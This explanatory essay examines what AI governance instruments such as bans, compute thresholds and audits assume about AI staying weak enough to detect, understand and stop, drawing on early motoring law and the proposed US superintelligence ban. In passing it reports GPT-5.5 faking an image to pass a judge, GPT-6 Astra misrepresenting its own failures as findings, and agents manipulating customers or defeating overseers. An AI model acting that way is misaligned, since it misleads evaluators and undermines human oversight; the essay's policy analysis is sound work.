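# What AI governance instruments assume about the limits of AI capability

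## What governance instruments take for granted

AI governance is the work of deciding how people may build and use artificial intelligence, and of making those decisions stick. Governments do much of it through law, and companies, courts and standards bodies do the rest. A governance instrument is a rule or arrangement meant to constrain how people build or use AI. An overseer is whoever checks or enforces it: a regulator, an auditor, a court, a company's own safety team, or the person at the screen while the system runs. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, lists proposals that run from pauses on development and licensing regimes to safety practices inside laboratories, controls on inputs, and agreements between states. The main instruments are these:

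- A ban forbids a kind of system or a use of it, and addresses the firms that would build, sell or use it.
- A compute threshold attaches legal duties to any model whose training took more than a set amount of computation. The duties fall on the developer.
- Export controls on chips forbid firms to sell advanced processors to certain buyers, often in order to hold back another state.
- A treaty binds states, which must then police the firms on their own territory.
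- An audit obliges a firm to let an examiner inspect a model or test it for dangerous abilities.
- A human oversight duty obliges a firm to give some person the means to follow what a system does and to overrule it.
- A licence makes a firm wait for permission before it trains or releases a model.
- Liability makes a firm pay for harm afterwards, usually because a victim sues.
- A shutdown order tells a firm, or whoever runs the computers, to switch a system off.

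None of the instruments on this list addresses the AI system itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulation places duties on organisations, which comply through their employees. This works well as long as the employees control the tools they work with. It works less well with AI agents, systems that plan and act over many steps with little human involvement, because the user sets the goal and the agent picks the means. A bank employee can read a rule against misleading customers, but an agent that writes to those customers follows the rule only as far as the bank and its suppliers have managed to train, instruct or restrict it. The AI company Anthropic, for example, automatically sends many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. Every instrument on the list works through this kind of control, which a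 firm must have before a regulator can require the firm to use it.

### The enforcement chain

The instruments differ in wording and timing, but they depend on the same sequence. Someone sets a rule, and someone detects a breach, understands what happened, and attributes it to a person or firm. Then a court, regulator or operator imposes a sanction or stops the activity. A licensing authority goes through this sequence before release, when it looks for a danger in an application and refuses permission if it finds one. A human operator may have to go through it in seconds.

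Once a rule is in place, the rest of the chain depends on three assumptions. Detectability is the assumption that an overseer can notice a forbidden system, activity or property in time to act. Comprehension is the assumption that humans can follow a system's reasoning or output well enough to judge it. The understanding link depends on comprehension, and so does much of attribution, because nobody can say whether the developer, the customer or bad luck caused a harm without some idea of how it happened. Enforcer superiority, which the last link requires, is the assumption that the enforcer can impose its decision even if the firm or the AI system resists. All three assumptions depend on bounded capability, the condition that an AI system stays weak enough for its overseers to detect, understand and stop what it does.

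Drafters seldom write down their assumptions about AI capability. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find three unstated assumptions in the European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI statute so far: that a system's boundaries can be defined when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility divides cleanly among human actors with defined roles. They think these assumptions are workable for conventional AI but fragile for agents. Reed and colleagues reach a similar view after examining data protection law, the AI Act, and British rules on online platforms and financial services. They find that regulators presume a firm can predict the risks of its activity, control them, and explain any failure.

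The supply chain makes attribution hard even when nobody hides anything. A developer knows a model's weaknesses but not what customers will do with it, and the firm that knows the task may never hear about those weaknesses. Some risks arise only when components from different companies interact, so attribution can fail even if every company understands its own part.

Much of this trouble comes from autonomy rather than superior ability. Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. It was plainly worse at the job than a shopkeeper, yet an agent like that already strains the premises of the AI Act. Claude's overseers could easily see that it had failed, and the harder case is an agent whose failures its overseers cannot recognise.

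Besides the three main assumptions, governance instruments make two narrower ones. The first is that the overseer has time to reach the end of the chain before the harm is complete. The second is that the harm is small enough for someone to pay for it. This matters because lawmakers often rely on large penalties to make up for weak detection. Suppose a breach earns a firm $100 million and regulators catch one breach in ten. The fine then has to exceed $1 billion before the breach loses money on average. A firm worth half that sum cannot pay such a fine, so the threat of it adds nothing to the threat of bankruptcy. Payment also cannot make up for some harms, such as a large loss of life.

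### Holding the text fixed

To test how much an instrument depends on these assumptions, we can keep its text fixed and see which link breaks first as the capability of the system it governs increases. The early motor car is a good test case because its capability rose quickly and Parliament recorded the complaints.

On 28 January 1896 Walter Arnold drove a Benz through the village of Paddock Wood in Kent at 8 miles per hour, where the limit was 2. According to Guinness World Records' *First person charged with a speeding offence*, a policeman chased him down on a bicycle. A magistrate fined him £4 7s on four counts, including ten shillings for speeding. Enforcement worked because the officer could see the breach, recognise it, catch the driver and bring him to court.

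Suppose the limit stays at 2 mph but the car does 30. Detection is easier, if anything, since nobody needs a stopwatch to see that the driver is breaking the law. But the officer's bicycle can't keep up, so the officer can neither stop the car nor attribute the offence to a driver. If the limit is closer to the speeds people actually drive, detection gets harder too. Parliament did raise the limit later in 1896, and by May 1902 the parliamentary record shows a minister, Charles Ritchie, citing the "very great difficulty" of estimating a car's speed (Hansard 1902). The Home Secretary reported that police in inner London could usually stop or identify drivers, but that police found it harder on less frequented roads and wanted some means of identification (Hansard 1903). A day earlier, one member had complained that the law was falling into contempt and called it absurd "to expect the police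 to check the speed of the cars" (Hansard 1903).

The speed limit survived because its enforcers got new equipment. The Motor Car Act 1903 made drivers display a registration mark, which let police enforce speed limits and issue fines, as Gloucestershire County Council's *Vehicle licensing records* explains. The same Act barred courts from convicting on one witness's opinion of a car's speed, which pushed the police towards timed traps, according to Solicitors Journal's *Hold your horses*. Constables no longer had to outrun a car, because they could use its number plate to look up an address.

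Overseers can sometimes work around a broken link, but the comparison with AI has a limit. With cars, the people evading the police were drivers and their friends. In 1906 the King's Bench Division dismissed an appeal in the case of a man named Little, who had warned motorists to be careful, because there was no evidence that the motorists had been speeding. A capable enough AI system might do some of the evading itself.

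### Failures with other causes

One obstacle in the motoring case was a lack of legal authority, which had little to do with the speed of cars. When a member complained that nobody had done anything to identify cars, the minister replied that he had no power to require numbering without legislation. Number plates needed only paint and metal.

Instruments often fail for lack of money, law or will, and such failures are very weak evidence about whether AI capability is bounded. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then the duties bind nobody, however capable the AI is. Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a reliance on standards that industry helps to write, a division of authority between national regulators and the EU's AI Office that may delay intervention, and a need for expertise that governments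 struggle to fund. Better funding and a clearer statute would largely fix these problems without any change in the AI.

The two kinds of failure can be separated by asking whether an overseer with ample funds, clear powers and every intention of using them would still fail. If so, capability is the cause, though real cases usually mix the two. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring the pipelines. This looks like a shortage of readers, which a rich company can fix by hiring. It becomes a capability problem once the output grows faster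 than anyone can hire, or once the readers cannot judge what they read.

### Three stages of capability

The capability gap is how far a system's ability in some domain exceeds that of its overseers. We can divide it into three stages. At stage one, the AI is less capable than the experts who oversee it, and a competent person can check its work directly. At stage two, it is more capable than individual experts but less capable than institutions with their instruments and other AI. No single reviewer can be relied on, but an organisation with enough tools and people can still catch and correct the system. At stage three, it is more capable than those institutions too. The car that Arnold's policeman dealt with on his bicycle was at stage one. Number plates and timed speed traps were responses to cars at stage two, and cars never reached stage three.

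*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of where AI stands in late 2026. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the index from 240 real freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the professional did, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

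In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 its successor Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%, according to the table accompanying Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Part of the rise probably comes from better test conditions. For the July results, the testers gave each model up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. This hardly matters to an overseer, who has to deal with the model together with its tools. The pace bears directly on the assumption that there is time to act. The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, while the EU took 40 months to get the AI Act from proposal to entry into force.

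A single percentage covers very uneven abilities. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate did not fall as the human working time rose. Transcribing music, quick for a skilled professional, stayed out of reach, while models finished some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. The research group Epoch AI tried its own staff's tasks on leading models, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best met 65% of the criteria for a human employee. In one pilot experiment GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, and then presented the failures as a finding about the models under test. None of six newer or comparable models met the employee standard in the follow-up by Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

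Other testers of Anthropic's newest model describe the same unevenness. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had Fable 5.2 rebuild a famously hard literature course and found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the model did not detect the problem. Because of this and other gaps in taste and judgment, he calls the model only "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual computer work (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). The evaluation organisation METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without Fable's strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). METR saw a substantial improvement on tasks with verifiable answers but thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

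The stage therefore depends on the domain. Parts of mathematics look like stage two. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) confirmed that Anthropic's Claude had helped to prove the hypothesis in a form that a computer checked line by line. Graphic design and research planning look like stage one. The stage that matters for an instrument is the one in the domain where its overseer has to judge, and judging other systems' work is a separate domain. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the index and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. On GPT-5.5, a model new to it, the judge reported a 17.9% success rate where human evaluators found 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom whose actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge could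 detect only by opening the file and looking at the geometry.

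## Bans and recognising the forbidden system

The overseers of a ban mainly have to judge whether a given system is of the forbidden kind. A laboratory can test petrol for lead, but it has no equivalent test for a kind of AI that the law defines by its abilities. Judges can get a system's abilities wrong even when they have its finished work, as the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index did with GPT-5.5.

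The argument for banning a dangerous kind of AI has four premises:

1. Lawmakers can define the forbidden system.
2. Overseers can recognise such a system before it becomes dangerous.
3. Overseers can find the people who are building it.
4. Overseers can make those people stop.

People who want a ban accept much of the burden of recognising the forbidden system. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) separates AI developments that governments should prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from those they should manage. Aguirre wants prohibitions to have definitions "as crisp as possible" and practical means of verification and enforcement. Aguirre would manage existing general-purpose AI rather than prohibit it, because it has too many grey areas.

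### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, as S.5493. It would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence in the United States. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system qualifies if it outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks (the cognitive test) or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (the disempowerment test). The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

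The prohibition covers superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics. According to Del Schlangen's critique of the bill (2026) in the libertarian magazine Reason, they include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Others are helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions, as reported in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, and deployment includes a company's internal use of the model.

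Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years in some cases, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, likens the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

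The bill has not become law. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. If it fails there, it will fail for political reasons, which are not evidence about the limits of AI. To test what the bill assumes about capability, we have to suppose that Congress passes it and funds the new department generously.

### Defining superintelligence

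The word "superintelligence" does not help identify the forbidden system, because people use it differently. Researchers generally use it for a theoretical AI that surpasses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. In the week the bill was introduced, Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, Roll Call reported.

Small changes in wording greatly change which systems a ban would cover. The sponsors' early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, which would include AGI. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The summary's wording would arguably cover Astra as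 Brockman described it, yet Astra failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. According to Stan, the introduced bill covers only systems that beat humans in most domains, which is a higher bar.

Neither version specifies which humans to compare the system with. Suppose examiners set a system 100 tasks, and it beats the average adult on 85 of them, a typical professional on 45 and the best specialist on 10. Compared with average adults, the system exceeds human performance on most tasks and its developer has committed a crime, but compared with professionals or the best specialist, it is legal. The choice of tasks matters just as much. If the examiners added 50 programming tasks on which the system beats professionals, its score against them would rise to 95 out of 150, or 63%, and the same system would be illegal.

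Drafters could fix most of this vagueness by naming the comparison group and publishing the list of tasks, so the weakness is in the law. But developers could then aim to stay just below the published threshold.

Nobody can run the disempowerment test in full, however it is drafted, because a system that passed would have disempowered humanity. Examiners have to test for parts of the ability, such as hacking or deception, and infer the rest. This need for partial tests is probably the best argument for listing precursors. How well examiners can measure such traits is a question for audits.

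### Recognising the system in time

A ban on finished superintelligence may not apply until such a system exists, when it could be too late to enforce the ban. Banning precursors would apply earlier but may cover models that millions of people already use.

To state the dilemma more exactly, let C be the capability of the best existing models, D the capability at which a system could defeat its overseers, and g the growth in capability between the moment a system crosses the legal line and the moment the overseers act on it. Suppose the legal line is at capability T. The ban leaves existing models alone only if T is greater than C, and it stops a dangerous system in time only if T + g is less than D. Both conditions can hold only if D − C is greater than g. In other words, the gap between today's best models and a system that could defeat its overseers must be larger than the capability a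 system can gain before the overseers act. Treating capability as a single number is a simplification, but it shows where each of the bill's definitions falls.

The disempowerment test puts T at D, since it forbids the system that could defeat its overseers, so any delay makes enforcement late. The precursor list puts T at or below about C. The cognitive test probably puts T between those two points, but how much room that leaves is unknown because nobody knows where D is. The rise in Remote Labor Index scores since October 2025 suggests that g can be large. If a department needed a year to test a system, decide and win in court, the developer could by then be running a much stronger system than the one the judgment covered.

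If a ban on superintelligence deters firms from building it, regulators have less need to detect violations. But a firm can comply only if it can tell before a training run that the run would produce a superintelligent system, and developers often learn what a model can do by training and testing it. According to the sponsors' summary, the ban would also penalise attempts. Criminal law ordinarily requires intent for an attempt, however, and a firm that trains a larger model to see what happens may not intend it to have any particular ability.

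### Precursors in models already on sale

Schlangen's critique in Reason, which relies mostly on the sponsors' own statements, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have. The sponsors' September press release said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both capabilities are on the list of precursors.

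The argument is weaker than it looks, because a court would apply the statute and not the press release. Whether the ban covers existing models depends on what "automate" means. If it means doing all AI research without people, the ban probably doesn't cover them, since METR thought Mythos 5.2 unlikely to be able to do that. If doing a large part of the work is enough, it probably does, since Anthropic's agents already work more hours than its employees.

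The alternative, "greatly accelerate", is no clearer. Reason cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. This implies that progress without AI would have been no more than about one and a half times the old rate, so AI made it at least a third faster. The bill contains no figure that a prosecutor could compare with this speedup.

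Other traits on the list apply to existing models, even without relying on the sponsors' interpretation. An ordinary reader would call GPT-5.5's faked bathroom picture an attempt to deceive humans. A defence lawyer could reply that the model had no intention to deceive, and the trial would then depend on what goes on inside a neural network. Many agents also rewrite their own stored instructions, which modifies their own functions in at least a weak sense. On a natural reading, the precursor ban very likely covers most frontier models on the market in late 2026.

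Supporters can answer that the bill should cover current models. In the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar said that AI models had already become "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and that Congress should ban systems too powerful to control. Together, those statements make current models an intended target of the bill. Some people inside the companies agree with the general aim. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

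The encyclopedia entry *Superintelligence ban* summarises the supporters' view that containment and control may fail once AI surpasses human intelligence, so that even limited experiments would be dangerous. On this view, drawing the line too late is the worse error, because nobody may be able to move it afterwards. Drawing it too early deprives people of useful products for some years, but a legislature can correct that. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, signed by the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a prohibition that could be lifted once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

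The argument is good if D may be close to C, and no one has shown that it isn't. But supporters then have to defend a law that covers the current frontier, which would ban today's leading products and have immediate drawbacks. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and has spoken warmly of medical breakthroughs. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a firm might keep the rest of its model. This seems plausible for a fairly separate body of knowledge, such as how to make a nerve agent, but much less so for the ability to do AI research, which consists largely of the programming and reasoning skills that customers pay for. The advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but withheld its endorsement and called for a more measured approach.

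### A narrower ban on self-improvement

Casar has since proposed a smaller bill. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, where AI helps to build more capable AI, which then does the same. In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority for the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. When asked how the ban would work, he referred to the larger bill. Reason notes that the larger bill uses the term once and never defines it.

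The narrower idea has the advantage of forbidding an activity, which leaves records. An inspector with access to a company could find out which systems proposed the experiments, wrote the training code and approved the next run, without having to decide how intelligent any of them was. The ban would also address g directly, because self-improvement could make capability grow faster than overseers can act.

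A ban on AI self-improvement still has to define which AI contributions it forbids. AI that corrects a typing error in training code helps to build the next model, and nobody wants to ban that. A workable statute might forbid a company to start a large training run unless named employees had chosen its design and could explain it. This rule would have some effect while AI is less capable than the researchers. Once the AI's proposals are too good for the researchers to judge, they may approve designs they don't understand, and the records will look the same as before. Violations of a ban on self-improvement are therefore easier to recognise at first than violations of a ban on superintelligence, but they eventually become hard to recognise too, because people can't understand the AI's work well enough.

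### Traits that need tools or time

A capability ban is harder to apply to a model that shows a forbidden trait only under favourable conditions, because it is unclear whether such a model has the trait. For example, a model might fail to break into a well-protected computer when a user simply asks it to, but succeed when given a set of hacking tools, a second model to criticise its plans and two weeks of running time.

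The sponsors' early summary partly answered this by counting any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" superhuman capabilities. Connecting a model to a web browser is clearly easy, but building specialised software around it clearly isn't if it takes a team of engineers six months, as it might. The phrase doesn't fit running a model for longer, which takes more money but no modification.

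Money for more attempts can greatly increase the chance of success. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking in on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. An examiner who allows 20 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing none succeed, and may well report that the trait is absent. A criminal who can pay for 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Lawmakers could choose among several tests, and each has a drawback. They could judge the model as its developer sells it, which is inexpensive and predictable but would miss what the imagined hacker could do with it. They could instead judge it with the best tools available anywhere, but then a legal model could become illegal because someone else published better software, and everyone with a copy would possess a forbidden system. The recklessness requirement would protect people who did not know about the new software,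 though it might not protect a developer that knew.

A fixed budget looks like the best option. The statute could say that a system has a trait if examiners can get the system to show it within, say, one month and $1 million of computing, using tools on a published list. Developers would know what test applied to them. The department would have to revise the budget as computing got cheaper, which is ordinary regulatory work. But the examiners would also need enough skill to draw out the system's full abilities, which becomes harder as those abilities exceed their own.

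An earlier Senate bill, S.2938 of 2025, included running time in its description of the systems its programme would examine. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, these systems might run for long periods without supervision, equal or outdo people at most kinds of thinking, and perhaps modify themselves to escape human control. Under the text on Congress.wiki, officials would test for signs of approaching superintelligence and give Congress options for dealing with it, including possible nationalisation. A vague definition does less damage in this bill than in a criminal statute, because a doubtful case leads to more reporting rather than a prison sentence. The drawback is that no work on these systems has to stop while Congress considers the report.

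### Finding and stopping the builders

The premise that regulators can find the builders is currently the easiest of the four to satisfy. Aguirre points out that the only known way to make powerful general AI requires massive computations, which are difficult and expensive. Few companies can afford them, and regulators know where to find those companies. A secret project is harder to find, and the main hope of doing so is to trace its hardware.

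The bill makes the task much larger by forbidding possession. Training a frontier model takes an enormous quantity of specialised chips, but software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to reproduce, as Aguirre notes. If a model with published weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) shows a single precursor, everyone who has downloaded it apparently possesses a banned system. The department would have to look for copies on private computers across the country. Any forbidden file would pose the same difficulty, because it comes from the ease of copying and not from the model's intelligence.

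The ban on internal deployment closes a serious gap, because a company could otherwise use a forbidden system for years without releasing it. But outsiders would lack their usual evidence, since users and independent testers learn a great deal about a public model, while only employees see an internal one. The department would depend on inspections, whistleblowers and the company's own reports. All of these can work as long as employees understand what the system can do.

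A government can easily stop a company if the company and its staff are in the country, and twenty years in prison is a serious threat to an executive. But a foreign laboratory has less to fear, and a domestic one might move. Aguirre therefore places prohibited development among the matters for international agreement. The bill would similarly have the new department work with the State Department towards an international ban. A British bill that the campaign group ControlAI drafted also seeks to prevent superintelligence "within the UK and beyond", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, though private members' bills of this sort very rarely become law. International agreement also faces political opposition, which would remain even if AI never improved again. In the week the Sanders bill was introduced, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a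 "globalist scheme to control" AI.

A system's capability becomes an obstacle to enforcing a ban only once the system exists. A system that meets the disempowerment test could, by definition, overcome the government that had banned it, and the sponsors' summary mentions overthrowing the US government as an example. The enforcer would then still be more powerful than the company, but not more powerful than the system the company built. According to the summary, the agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which raises the separate problem of enforcing a shutdown order.

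### Bans on uses

A legislature can also ban a use of AI without restricting the underlying ability. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nude images (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The four premises are far easier to meet here. Lawmakers can define the forbidden result in lay terms. An official can recognise a nudification app from its advertising or by trying it, and a victim can recognise a fake image of herself. Neither needs to know how the model works or how it would perform on tests. The seller needs customers, so it cannot easily hide. The harm to each victim can be severe, but no single image stops the authorities from acting, so enforcement is still worthwhile after the harm has occurred.

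Rising capability changes little in this argument. A better model makes a more convincing fake, but the person shown in it still knows that she never posed for it. The number of cases is more likely to be a problem. As image models get cheaper and run on home computers, more people can make such pictures without an app or a seller, and the police may have far more cases than they can investigate. This is mainly a problem of resources, since more staff would help.

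Bans on particular uses have a weakness too, because they depend on someone being able to see the forbidden use. The EU's AI Act also prohibits systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in seriously harmful ways. This is harder to notice than nudification, which produces a picture the victim can point to, because a victim of skilful manipulation may believe the decision was entirely her own. Manipulation also gets harder to detect as systems get better at persuasion. Agents add a further difficulty because the user may choose only the goal. If a shopkeeper tells an agent to increase sales and the agent starts manipulating customers because it works, the forbidden use takes place without any person having chosen it. An overseer would have to follow the agent's conversations closely to find out.

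## Compute thresholds, chip controls and treaty verification

Officials who cannot judge what a model can do may still be able to find out how much computation went into it. The chips that train a frontier model run for weeks or months, in buildings whose electricity use is hard to hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why computing power, or compute, is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models: officials can detect large training runs, governments can deny people the chips, and inspectors can count the operations the chips perform. Very few firms make those chips. In 2023, TSMC of Taiwan dominated production of the most advanced processors, and only Samsung and Intel competed with it. Aguirre compares compute with enriched uranium, which is also scarce and hard to produce, and adds that manufacturers can build security features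 into a chip.

The case for regulating AI through compute assumes that a dangerous ability takes a great deal of training compute to produce, and that this much compute takes thousands of advanced chips working together. It also assumes that overseers can find those chips, measure what the owners do with them, and keep them from anyone who breaks the rules. If these assumptions hold, overseers need very little insight into the AI itself, because even a model that outperformed every inspector would have needed a large data center to train.

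### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Unless they rebut it, they must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

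California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires every developer above the threshold to publish a transparency report with each new model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send summaries of the risks from internal deployment to the state.

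Neither law caps training or requires developers to ask permission. If an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, ten thousand of them would reach the EU threshold in 23 days and California's in about seven and a half months.

Developers can know a model's training compute in advance, unlike its abilities, because they have to reserve the chips. The AI Act relies on this when it requires developers to notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). But Ansari finds that the EU has no independent technical means of checking reported compute or discovering unreported training runs. More funding and stronger powers could largely fix this.

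### A fixed line and a falling requirement

Regulators who set legal thresholds in training operations assume that a given capability will keep needing a large, visible amount of training compute. In the past, this requirement has fallen quickly because developers keep finding better algorithms and training data. If a capability needs C operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it will need C / r^t operations.

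*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a historical rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, after three years. A developer could then produce it with 37% of the compute that triggers the EU's duties and less than 4% of the compute that triggers California's.

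The compute needed for a given capability probably falls faster than threefold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, the same capability needs only 10^23 operations after three years. The table adds a low and a high estimate.

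| Fall in required compute per year | Source of the rate | Needed after three years, starting from 10^26 | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4.9 years |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 60 times | MIRI | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's low figure, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the training data and model size fixed, so it leaves out the gains from better data, which Ho thinks may be most of the progress. The high figure, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, tracks how little compute a developer needs to match a level that an earlier model has already reached. A regulator worried about a dangerous ability spreading should care about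 the second quantity, but it is very hard to measure because developers seldom publish their training compute and the tests used to compare models soon become too easy. Ho says his own guess could change from day to day.

Small developers may well gain less than these rates imply, because some innovations help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. In Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer with few chips would miss much of that benefit. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23, so it is unknown how much this effect protects a threshold at 10^25.

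Lawmakers expected compute thresholds to become outdated. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the EU threshold should change with algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Regulators must still decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 operations and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26, which would spare the regulator from overseeing many unremarkable models. But a regulator who wants to keep covering models above a fixed level of danger has to lower the threshold as the compute needed to reach that level falls. California's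 reviewers must keep the definition at the frontier, even though the legislature found in the same statute that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, a fixed threshold would eventually miss models it was meant to cover, even if every model were obedient and easy to understand. AI capability contributes indirectly, because AI that does useful research makes the compute requirement fall faster.

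### Capability from other sources

A developer can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Drawing on a 2025 analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that scaling up pre-training, the long first phase of training, now accounts for less of the gain in capability. They describe a technique that let Qwen3-4B, a small model with published weights, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Benchmarks are narrow, and Goemans and colleagues accept that longer computation can make up for a weaker model only within limits.

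The thresholds count computation during training but not during use. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, depended on pre-training remaining the main source of progress. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, offers a partial answer. If a model becomes dangerous only after an enormous amount of computation during use, only large data centres can supply that computation, and overseers may already be watching them.

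Giving a model tools has a similar effect at lower cost. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Once someone has built such a system, others can copy the design without training a model.

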